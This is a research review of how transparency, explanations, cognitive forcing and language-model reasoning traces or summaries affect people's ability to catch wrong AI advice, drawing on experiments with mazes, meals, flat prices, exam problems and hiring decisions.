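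These crews supervised automation as it worked, while the planner accepted or rejected one recommendation after another. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether experts are better than students at rejecting wrong advice. But they show that transparency can help trained professionals, and that a benefit found with simple automation may not carry over to a system that acts on its own. Designers of AI agents that carry out long sequences of steps have more reason to be concerned by the third study than reassured by the first two.

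### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of the research have reached different conclusions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites three reviews, including a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

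These findings conflict less than they seem to. Rajabiyazdi found the evidence too uncertain to establish an average benefit, which does not mean that transparency has no effect. She was also asking about the average across all comparable studies, including those not yet run. That average is harder to estimate when the effect varies more between studies.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose ten experiments find an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, and each result has a standard error of 0.25. If the true benefit hardly varies between experiments (a standard deviation of 0.1), the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from about 0.13 to 0.47, and a reviewer would conclude that transparency helps. If the true benefit varies a lot (a standard deviation of 0.5), the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, and the reviewer could not draw that conclusion because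 the interval includes zero.

The real effects seem to vary a lot. Transparency lowered correct rejections in the experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, left them unchanged in most of the vehicle experiments, and raised them sharply in the first RoboLeader experiment. The six experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues pooled were much more alike, so pooling them could answer a narrower question more clearly.

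The reviews may also be measuring different outcomes. The accuracy of automation use covers only how people respond to advice, while task performance can include everything else they have to do. A reviewer could record the first RoboLeader experiment as showing a large benefit, an uncertain one or none, depending on which result she used. When people were given a reason for each suggestion, they accepted far fewer of the wrong ones. Their correct decisions rose from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The number of threats they spotted on the cameras barely changed.

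The aids in these experiments were usually right, so average accuracy could clearly improve even if people caught no more errors. For a designer who needs people to catch errors, the pooled correct rejection rate from the vehicle experiments is more useful than either meta-analysis, although it covers only one task. The first RoboLeader experiment suggests that people could exceed that rate if the display gives them a reason they can compare with something they already know.

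## When an explanation helps people check a recommendation

Machine-learning researchers have tested a wider range of explanations than RoboLeader's short reasons, mostly with software that predicts a price, sorts a text into one of two groups or answers a multiple-choice question. Each explanation covers a single prediction. It might highlight the words that most influenced the prediction, or list the features the software used and the weight it gave each one.

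### Pricing flats with the working on show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. The model multiplied each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some people saw these amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the model's price, which was the same in both cases.

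One flat shown at the end of the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, which made its price much too high. People who were shown the model's calculation could see the cause of the mistake, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who weren't shown the calculation. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

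Seeing how the model calculated its answers helped people predict them. People who saw a version with only two features were best at guessing the price it would give. Evidently, people can predict a model's answer and still not notice that it is absurd.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The numbers on the screen may have caused information overload, distracting people from how unusual the flat was. People also guessed what price the model would predict before giving their own estimate, and those who guessed well may have stayed too close to that high figure.

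In the third experiment, people priced every flat before they knew about the model. Seeing how the model worked out its prices made no significant difference to how well they corrected its large mistakes. In the fourth, people did not try to guess the model's price, but those who saw its working still corrected its mistakes less. The difference was not significant among people who were also warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

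The harm therefore doesn't depend on guessing the model's price first, and drawing attention to the unusual flat seems to remove it. The evidence that information overload causes the harm is weaker, because the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which gives people very little to read, and in the earlier experiments the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected mistakes. Perhaps seeing how the price was calculated made it look justified. The warning would help in either case, because it told people which flats to consider more carefully. These conclusions all rest on very few unusual flats.

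### Explanations that persuade people either way

Many earlier studies had found that people made more accurate decisions with explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a problem with these studies. When the AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their score, even if they check nothing. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent, so letting the AI decide alone would have raised the score further.

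The more demanding goal is *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. To give people a fair chance of reaching it, Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, where the AI was 84 per cent accurate, and answering questions from a law-school admission test, where it was 65 per cent accurate. Everyone with an AI saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted parts of the review or gave a short argument for the answer to the test question.

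On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent. They scored 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of that answer. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but the explanations did not improve their scores. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages don't show that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the test questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes on books were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to ignore the AI.

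The researchers found no software that could write a reasonable explanation for the test questions, so one of them wrote an argument for each answer, right or wrong, in the same style. Participants therefore read the best case a person could make for whatever answer the AI had picked. This is a severe test, but it shows that a well-written argument can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI's answer was not enough, because they still had to find the right one themselves. They seemed to like the explanations, though. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw a human-written version called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of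 those who saw only its confidence.

### Why verification matters

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offered a simple theory of why explanations so often disappoint. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person and an AI can do better together only if the person accepts the AI's help where it is right and replaces its answer where it is wrong.
2. To do that, the person needs some way to tell whether a particular answer is right. Doing the whole task again would work, but then the AI has saved no effort.
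3. An explanation therefore helps to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify.
4. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which seldom settles whether the answer is right. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one.
5. Many tasks have no easy check at all, whatever the explanation.
6. So most explanations won't produce complementary performance.

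The important property is *verifiability*, which is how easily a user can confirm that an answer is right compared with doing the task alone. It depends on the question as well as the explanation. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can check whether the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall. The list of amounts in the flat-pricing model is just as clear, but adding them up confirms only that the model added correctly. To know whether the price is right, the buyer still needs to know what similar flats sell for.

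These examples, most of them from Fok and Weld, show how much depends on the question:

| Question | Explanation | What the user can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Does this maze have a way out? | A route to the exit | That it does, if the route is legal. A route through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other |
| Which of three exits is nearest? | The route to one of them | Only that this exit can be reached |
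| Where was Albert Einstein born? | A passage from a trusted source | The answer |
| Is this film review positive? | The phrases that influenced the AI most | Very little, since the rest of the review may outweigh them |
| Will this borrower repay the loan? | The weights given to income and debt | Very little, since the outcome also depends on later events |

If the theory is right, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help people check a single decision. An AI could guess the exit, find a route afterwards and present the route as its reasoning. The explanation would misrepresent how the AI chose, but it would be just as useful for checking the answer. It would be a poor guide to how the AI will behave next time, and Fok and Weld think faithful explanations are more useful for predicting that.

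Even an inaccurate AI could help if its answers were easy to verify. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the right label for an image out of 1,000 only 10 per cent of the time. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and can always tell whether the AI is right, would accept its correct answers and label the other images herself. Her accuracy would rise to 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

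To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether, in their judgement, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In 24 tasks, they did not. In 21 of those, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without the explanations. In all five tasks where people could verify the answer, people working with the AI outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but five tasks is a small number, and Fok and Weld could have known each study's result before deciding how to classify it.

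A bigger difficulty is that people don't always check when they can. In the vehicle task, planners rejected no more of the wrong plans with the fuller display, even though people could find most of the errors in a similar display when Gegoff and colleagues asked them about it. An explanation may have to be verifiable to help, but being verifiable doesn't ensure that it will.

Proving the right answer may not be strictly necessary either. An explanation can still expose an error, as when it shows that an AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept this but think such obvious errors are rare. They add that the diagnosis might still be correct, and that a doctor who rejects the AI's reasoning has to read the scan from scratch.

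### When checking is much cheaper than doing

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's suggestion affects people's decisions in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 people tried to work out which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route always went through a wall.

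Some invented numbers show why the size of the maze should matter. Suppose that solving a large maze takes 180 seconds and tracing the highlighted route takes 20. Someone who traces every route, and solves the maze only when the route is wrong, spends an average of 20 + 0.2 × 180 = 56 seconds. In a small maze that takes 12 seconds to solve and 8 to trace, the same strategy takes 10.4 seconds, so the route saves almost nothing. In general, with *s* for solving time, *v* for tracing time and *a* for the AI's accuracy, tracing first is quicker than solving every maze when

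v + (1 − a)s < s, or v < a × s

People can also accept the suggestion without checking it, which takes no time. This is tempting in a large maze with no route shown, because the only way to check is to solve the maze. Showing a route reduces the effort enough that people may check instead.

The results broadly fitted this reasoning. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who didn't. There was no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, though the route may have helped in the medium ones too. On the scale used in the analysis, the estimated benefit was 1.7 in the large mazes (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 2.8) and 0.9 in the medium ones (−0.3 to 2.1), and these intervals overlap a lot.

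The clearest evidence about the effort of checking comes from changing the explanation instead of the maze. Some people saw the same kind of route in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as people with no explanation. Both versions contained what people needed to check the answer, but the words took more work to follow.

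Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the error as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. This result has limited practical use, because an AI that could mark its own mistakes could usually avoid them, but it does show that people would reject the AI's suggestion when its error was obvious.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. This fits the earlier rule for when checking is worth the effort, and suggests that people follow something like it. But in the voluntary-display experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, higher stakes hardly changed how often people asked for more information. The 50-fold difference in pay may have been easier to notice, or people may respond to stakes only when they know how to check.

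The experimenters made every wrong route cross a wall, so anyone who traced the route carefully would find the error. Real explanations reveal errors less reliably. Fok and Weld also based their maze example on this work, so the mazes are a better illustration of their theory than an independent test of it.

An explanation might help even if it is incomplete. Fok and Weld predicted that a route covering 90 per cent of the way to the exit would still help, because little work would remain. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment with results consistent with this prediction. Partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, although complete solutions reduced it more.

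### Making people think before they see the advice

Designers can also keep the same explanation but change when people see it. A *cognitive forcing function* is an intervention that interrupts a quick judgement to make someone think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

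Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three alternatives to showing people an AI's suggestion immediately. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI. The simulated AI was right three times in four, and when it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

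The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove. It combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them accept fewer wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Their overall score also hardly changed. Since they gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, they must have lost roughly 5 points on the rest. Part of the benefit therefore came from people being more reluctant to follow the AI, like the warier planner in the earlier worked example.

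Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least. People who preferred or trusted a system more tended to perform worse when the AI was wrong, but the average differences in liking between designs with and without forcing were small. On a five-point scale, agreement that they would like to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

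A designer might accept some annoyance in return for fewer errors, but users might stop using the system. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects doctors and lawyers to put up with more friction than consumers, who "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". His prediction is reasonable, but the meal experiment couldn't test it because participants couldn't switch to an easier system.

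The benefits may also have been unequal. Buçinca and colleagues divided people by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, a completely correct answer required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. Forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among high scorers. Among low scorers, it rose from 3 to about 6 per cent, which was not a significant change. The share who chose the right ingredient to remove rose more evenly, from 8 to 29 per cent among high scorers and from 9 to 26 per cent among low scorers. Forcing helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but the high scorers were perhaps better at finding the best replacement.

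In a later experiment with 373 participants, described in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that pausing helps only when people can check the recommendation. Someone who pauses over a photograph of a meal can spot rice that the AI missed, but nobody can tell from a patient's file whether he will become violent. Differences in the interventions or participants may also explain the result. To find out, an experiment would need to vary both the pause and the ease of checking.

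### What changes with better models

Several of these experiments used no real AI to produce the answers people judged. The maze and meal experiments used simulated systems, and a person wrote the arguments for the law-school questions. These results are still relevant to newer models because they concern how people respond to a convincing reason, a tedious check or a suggestion they see before they have thought about the problem. People probably haven't changed much in those respects, although experience with AI could make them more or less careful.

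Other conclusions depend on the system. The experiments with beer reviews, book reviews and law-school test questions used RoBERTa, an early language model. Current models answer far more of the law-school questions correctly than RoBERTa's 65 per cent, which leaves people fewer errors to correct and makes complementary performance harder to reach. If the remaining errors are also less obvious than a wall across a path or a missing bowl of rice, people will find a smaller share of them with the same effort. Whether this happens has to be measured for each system and task.

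The experiments also cover only a narrow part of what people now do with AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that research on overreliance has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. A chatbot usually explains itself in prose, so checking its explanation may be more like following written directions ("left, up, right") through a large maze than tracing a line drawn through it.

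## Reading a language model's reasoning

Many language models now generate pages of reasoning before they answer. This *reasoning trace* may contain a plan, some sums, a false start and a correction. If the planner asks one of these models to plan the coastal search, she might be able to look through the trace for any mention of rain, depending mostly on whose model she uses.

### What users get to see

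Some users get the full trace, some get only the answer, and others get a *reasoning summary*, a shortened account that replaces the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company doesn't reveal the raw traces of its commercial models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Developers can request a summary instead. But for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the models to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it.

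Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar policy for the company's commercial Claude models. No setting returns the raw trace. A different model summarizes it, and the newer Claude models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, list Google among the companies that show summaries. For their experiment, they used DeepSeek R1, which gives access to the full trace.

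The OpenAI and Anthropic pages describe what developers receive, and developers decide how much of it to show in their apps. So a planner who uses a commercial model will usually see a summary of its reasoning written by another model, if she sees any reasoning at all. If the summary doesn't mention rain, she can't tell whether the full trace did. Even a full trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

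### Judging answers that people can't check

Palod and colleagues studied how a language model's reasoning affects people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each in maths, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

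Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the others also saw its full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. Other language models wrote the summaries and arguments.

The researchers measured *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

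| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 41% |

The figures for wrong answers are calculated from two of the other columns. Half the answers were wrong, so the share of all answers that people judged correctly is the average of the share of correct answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. People with traces accepted 76.0 per cent of the correct answers and judged 60.4 per cent of all answers correctly, so they must have rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8 per cent of the wrong answers and accepted the other 55.2 per cent. Another table in the paper gives slightly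 different figures, with people accepting 54 per cent of the wrong answers with or without a trace.

Traces therefore raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points but hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. The fuller display had a similar effect in the vehicle task.

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, entirely because people accepted more of the right ones. Sensitivity (d′), which measures this ability, works out at about 0.19 for people who saw only the answer, 0.58 for people who saw the trace and 0.54 for people who saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative" because, in their view, both make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures for traces don't fit this description, since a purely persuasive trace would have raised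 acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

False trust is an awkward measure of this. According to the paper's introduction, traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it. But it was highest among people who saw only the answer. It was lower with traces because people accepted more correct answers, so wrong ones made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted.

The measure of false trust also depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If R1 had been wrong on one answer in ten, and people had still accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, false trust would have been between 7 and 9 per cent in every group. The figures of over 40 per cent therefore don't show how often users of a more reliable model are misled.

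After each problem, participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments helpful, but only 56.5 per cent of the traces. However, a different model had written those arguments afterwards, independently of R1's reasoning.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, and the published figures imply that they rejected only about one in six of the wrong answers. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36 per cent of the time. The share of wrong answers differed much less, at about 45 per cent when the trace seemed helpful and about 56 per cent when it didn't. People treated an unhelpful trace as a much stronger sign of a wrong answer than it was.

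### Arguments for and against

People who read arguments on both sides accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. They also accepted more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues compare the format to peer review, where reviewers set out the strengths and weaknesses of a paper and someone else decides. This would plausibly help people who can't solve the problem, because they would struggle to think of the objections themselves.

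The evidence is limited, though, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 6 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. People who read both sides also judged no more answers correctly than people who read the trace, because they accepted fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

The better format therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the model were wrong one time in ten and people behaved as in the experiment, those who read the trace would judge correctly 73 per cent of the time and those who read both sides 66 per cent. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be reliable, so these figures only illustrate how the comparison can change.

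A language model told to argue against a correct answer will usually come up with something, so the format helps only if the objections to wrong answers are more convincing than the objections to right ones. Designers shouldn't assume that they will be. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's second most likely answer made people agree with the AI less often but did not make them significantly more accurate.

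### More trust without better scores

A larger experiment tested traces on people who could work on the problems themselves. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the US law-school admission test. Participants had to send the AI at least one message about each problem and could then send as many more as they liked. The AI got only five of the ten problems right by itself.

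| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems right, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had right | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw full traces did significantly worse than the others, but the traces may not have been the cause. The other groups used GPT-5, whose full traces aren't available, so the researchers gave this group a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but GPT-5 may still have been more helpful with follow-up questions.

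The researchers also hid the final answer from the full-trace group until participants pressed a button, hoping that they would form their own answer first. This resembles the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so it might reduce reliance on wrong answers. It could also have left some people to work out the answer from a long and confusing trace. To separate the effects of the trace and the button, researchers would have to show the same model's answer with and without its trace, and with and without the button.

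The comparison between the summary group and the answer-only group has fewer confounding differences, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing a button. Summaries raised trust but made almost no difference to scores. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.37 problems worse with summaries to 0.23 problems better, so a large benefit is unlikely. People in the summary group also spent longer on the study, averaging 59 minutes compared with 43.

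The scores combine problems the AI got right with problems it got wrong, so a summary could have helped on one kind and hurt on the other. The experiment also did not test letting users choose whether to open the reasoning, which Fernandes and colleagues describe as typical of ChatGPT. People who open it only when an answer looks odd might benefit more from it.

On average, people in all three groups overestimated how well they had done, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. Some participants described habits that would explain this. In the full-trace group, 35 per cent used the AI mainly as a source of answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 21 per cent worked out their own answer first and compared it with the AI's reasoning. In the summary group, these shares were 28 and 29 per cent. Participants wrote these descriptions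 afterwards, so they may not match what people did.

### Finding a planted error

People can be very good at finding a mistake in a short reasoning trace. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people each looked for errors in the reasoning for one problem, which they saw in six formats in random order. The researchers had planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces.

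| Format | People who preferred it | Planted errors located | Sound traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the details | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common of several solutions | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

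Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain steps better. The most popular format was only slightly preferred, by 13 of 50 people (26 per cent) compared with 11 (22 per cent). Splitting a problem into smaller ones was as popular as plain steps and almost as good for locating errors, though people more often saw errors in traces that had none. The gap between plain steps and a plan followed by steps is better evidence for the conclusion. A plan gives the reader more to look at, and a mistake in carrying it out may be harder to notice when the plan is sensible.

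Some of the other comparisons are less fair. On factual questions, the researchers could plant errors cleanly in only two formats, the templates and the series of smaller problems, so the poor result for templates may partly reflect harder material. With 50 people and six formats, each percentage also comes from a small number of judgments. The false alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent, for example, match 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

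A high success rate with plain steps doesn't mean people would catch 95 per cent of a chatbot's mistakes. The traces averaged about four steps, and each faulty trace contained a single error that the researchers had made sure readers could locate. The participants, recruited in university classes, also knew they were looking for errors. Participants in the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues likewise found most errors when they knew a question about them was coming.

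### Missing steps and confident wording

An omission should be harder to notice than a wrong sum, because there is nothing on the page to draw the reader's attention to it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people, each of whom read one short piece of reasoning about whether a scene, shown as a picture with some text, was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that wasn't in the scene.

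When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, people said yes for 69 per cent of the reasoning with a contradiction, 66 per cent with an invented detail and 39 per cent with an omission. They also said yes for 15.5 per cent of the sound reasoning, so some people who said yes when there was an omission may have been guessing or objecting to something else.

People trusted reasoning with a missing step almost as much as sound reasoning (2.9 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale). The same study found that omissions were the most common kind of error in the reasoning of six AI models, so people may most often encounter the kind of error they are worst at noticing.

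Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the reasoning. Some people read tentative phrases such as "perhaps", and others read confident ones such as "it is evident that". Confident wording reduced the odds that someone would report an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording. If two-thirds of readers would report an error when the wording was neutral, about 55 per cent would do so when it was confident. Agreement with the AI and trust in it hardly changed. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so part of the effect may be that readers were less likely to report errors in general, whether or not the reasoning was flawed.

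Moral judgments are an unusual test because people can reasonably disagree about the conclusion and about which steps matter. *Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used factual claims instead. The 68 participants took the AI's advice more often when its reasoning was correct, so they were responding to the content and not only to the presence of an explanation. They also took the advice more often when the reasoning sounded certain and less often when it sounded uncertain.

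Confident wording would be a useful sign of accuracy if language models used it only when they were right. Park and colleagues set the tone independently of the facts, so in their study it gave readers no indication of accuracy. If a planner reads that the route is "clearly" the fastest, the word "clearly" is no reason to skip the weather check.

Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay, and only on request. With 68 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect of timing.

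### When the user knows something the model doesn't

The planner may also know about rain that the model cannot detect, perhaps because a colleague on the coast has just phoned. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people faced a similar problem. They acted as hiring managers and used ratings to decide whether to hire candidates. After the participant made an initial decision, an AI that saw the candidate's ratings for education and experience gave a recommendation.

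For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same two ratings as the AI. For the next 20, they also saw a personality rating, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
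| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in all three groups used the personality rating, and it improved their decisions a lot. But those who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often and gained 2 to 3 points less from the information only they had. The title's phrase "crowds out" is a strong one for an effect of this size. Part of the smaller gain may also be because their decisions were already better without that information. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning modestly improved decisions when people had the same information as the AI.

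Still, over thousands of decisions, an operator would make noticeably fewer good ones. The experiment also made it easy to remember what information the AI lacked, whereas real users often have to work out for themselves what the model doesn't know. A hiring manager who has interviewed a candidate may not realise that the AI has no information about the interview, especially after reading several sensible paragraphs about the candidate's experience.

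In the first RoboLeader experiment, by contrast, reasons helped people reject bad suggestions, probably because each reason included a danger that they could compare with the commander's messages. The reasoning about job candidates covered education and experience but not personality, so people had to weigh a low personality rating against reasoning that didn't contradict it.

### How long a trace takes to read

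Brief and extensive reasoning persuaded the hiring managers about equally, so a longer trace isn't necessarily more convincing, but it takes much longer to check. According to OpenAI's guide, the reasoning behind one response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, or word fragments. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a 10,000-token trace is about 7,500 words, which takes half an hour to read.

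Suppose the planner would need 40 minutes to draw up the search plan herself, and the model's plans are right 80 per cent of the time. By the rule from the maze experiments, checking first saves time only if it takes less than 0.8 × 40 = 32 minutes. Reading the trace would barely save time, even if it revealed every mistake. A four-step trace like those in the study by Lim and colleagues, however, would take her well under a minute to read.

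Full traces are also demanding and frustrating to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed different kinds of reasoning to four groups of 25 people. On a five-point scale, people rated the mental demand of DeepSeek R1's raw traces at 4.65 and that of summaries of the traces at 2.87. They rated their frustration at 4.58 for the traces and 2.04 for the summaries.

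People also agreed more strongly that the summaries had no major gaps or missing steps, rating them 4.54 compared with 3.33 for the traces. Yet the researchers had made the summaries by asking a language model to condense each trace to under 100 words, so a summary could hardly have had fewer missing steps than its trace. A short, smooth account seems to make gaps harder to notice, although Bhambri and colleagues collected only ratings and did not test whether people could find errors.

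Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in workload between full traces, summaries and answers alone. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflicting results. Bhambri and colleagues asked people to read and rate the reasoning, while Fernandes and colleagues' participants were solving logic problems and could ignore most of it. Several participants in the full-trace group still complained about the length, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down".

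*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes how people try to diagnose errors in long reasoning traces. Participants found the traces repetitive and badly organised, and had trouble following them when a model corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea. To find errors, some judged the initial plan, some examined the main assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Many ended up checking a step with a web search or against what they already knew.

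If the planner wants to know whether it will rain, searching the web may be sensible. Checking a forecast is faster than reading 7,500 words of reasoning, and the forecast doesn't depend on the model. A trace can still save her time if it shows what to look up, such as an assumption that the weather will be dry. A summary that kept this assumption would work just as well, but the model writing the summary has no sure way to identify which assumptions are wrong.

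### What decides whether reading helps

People located 95.5 per cent of the errors planted in short, plain traces, but people who read R1's full traces rejected fewer than half of its wrong answers. The length of the traces explains part of the difference, but traces also make an answer easier to verify only for people who can judge the steps. Someone looking for a false premise in a short problem can compare each step with the question, while a high-school graduate reading about advanced physics often can't tell whether a step is valid.

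Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem, which gives some evidence on this. The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether the AI's answer was right.

| | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Full trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary | 79% | 52% | 57% |
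| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

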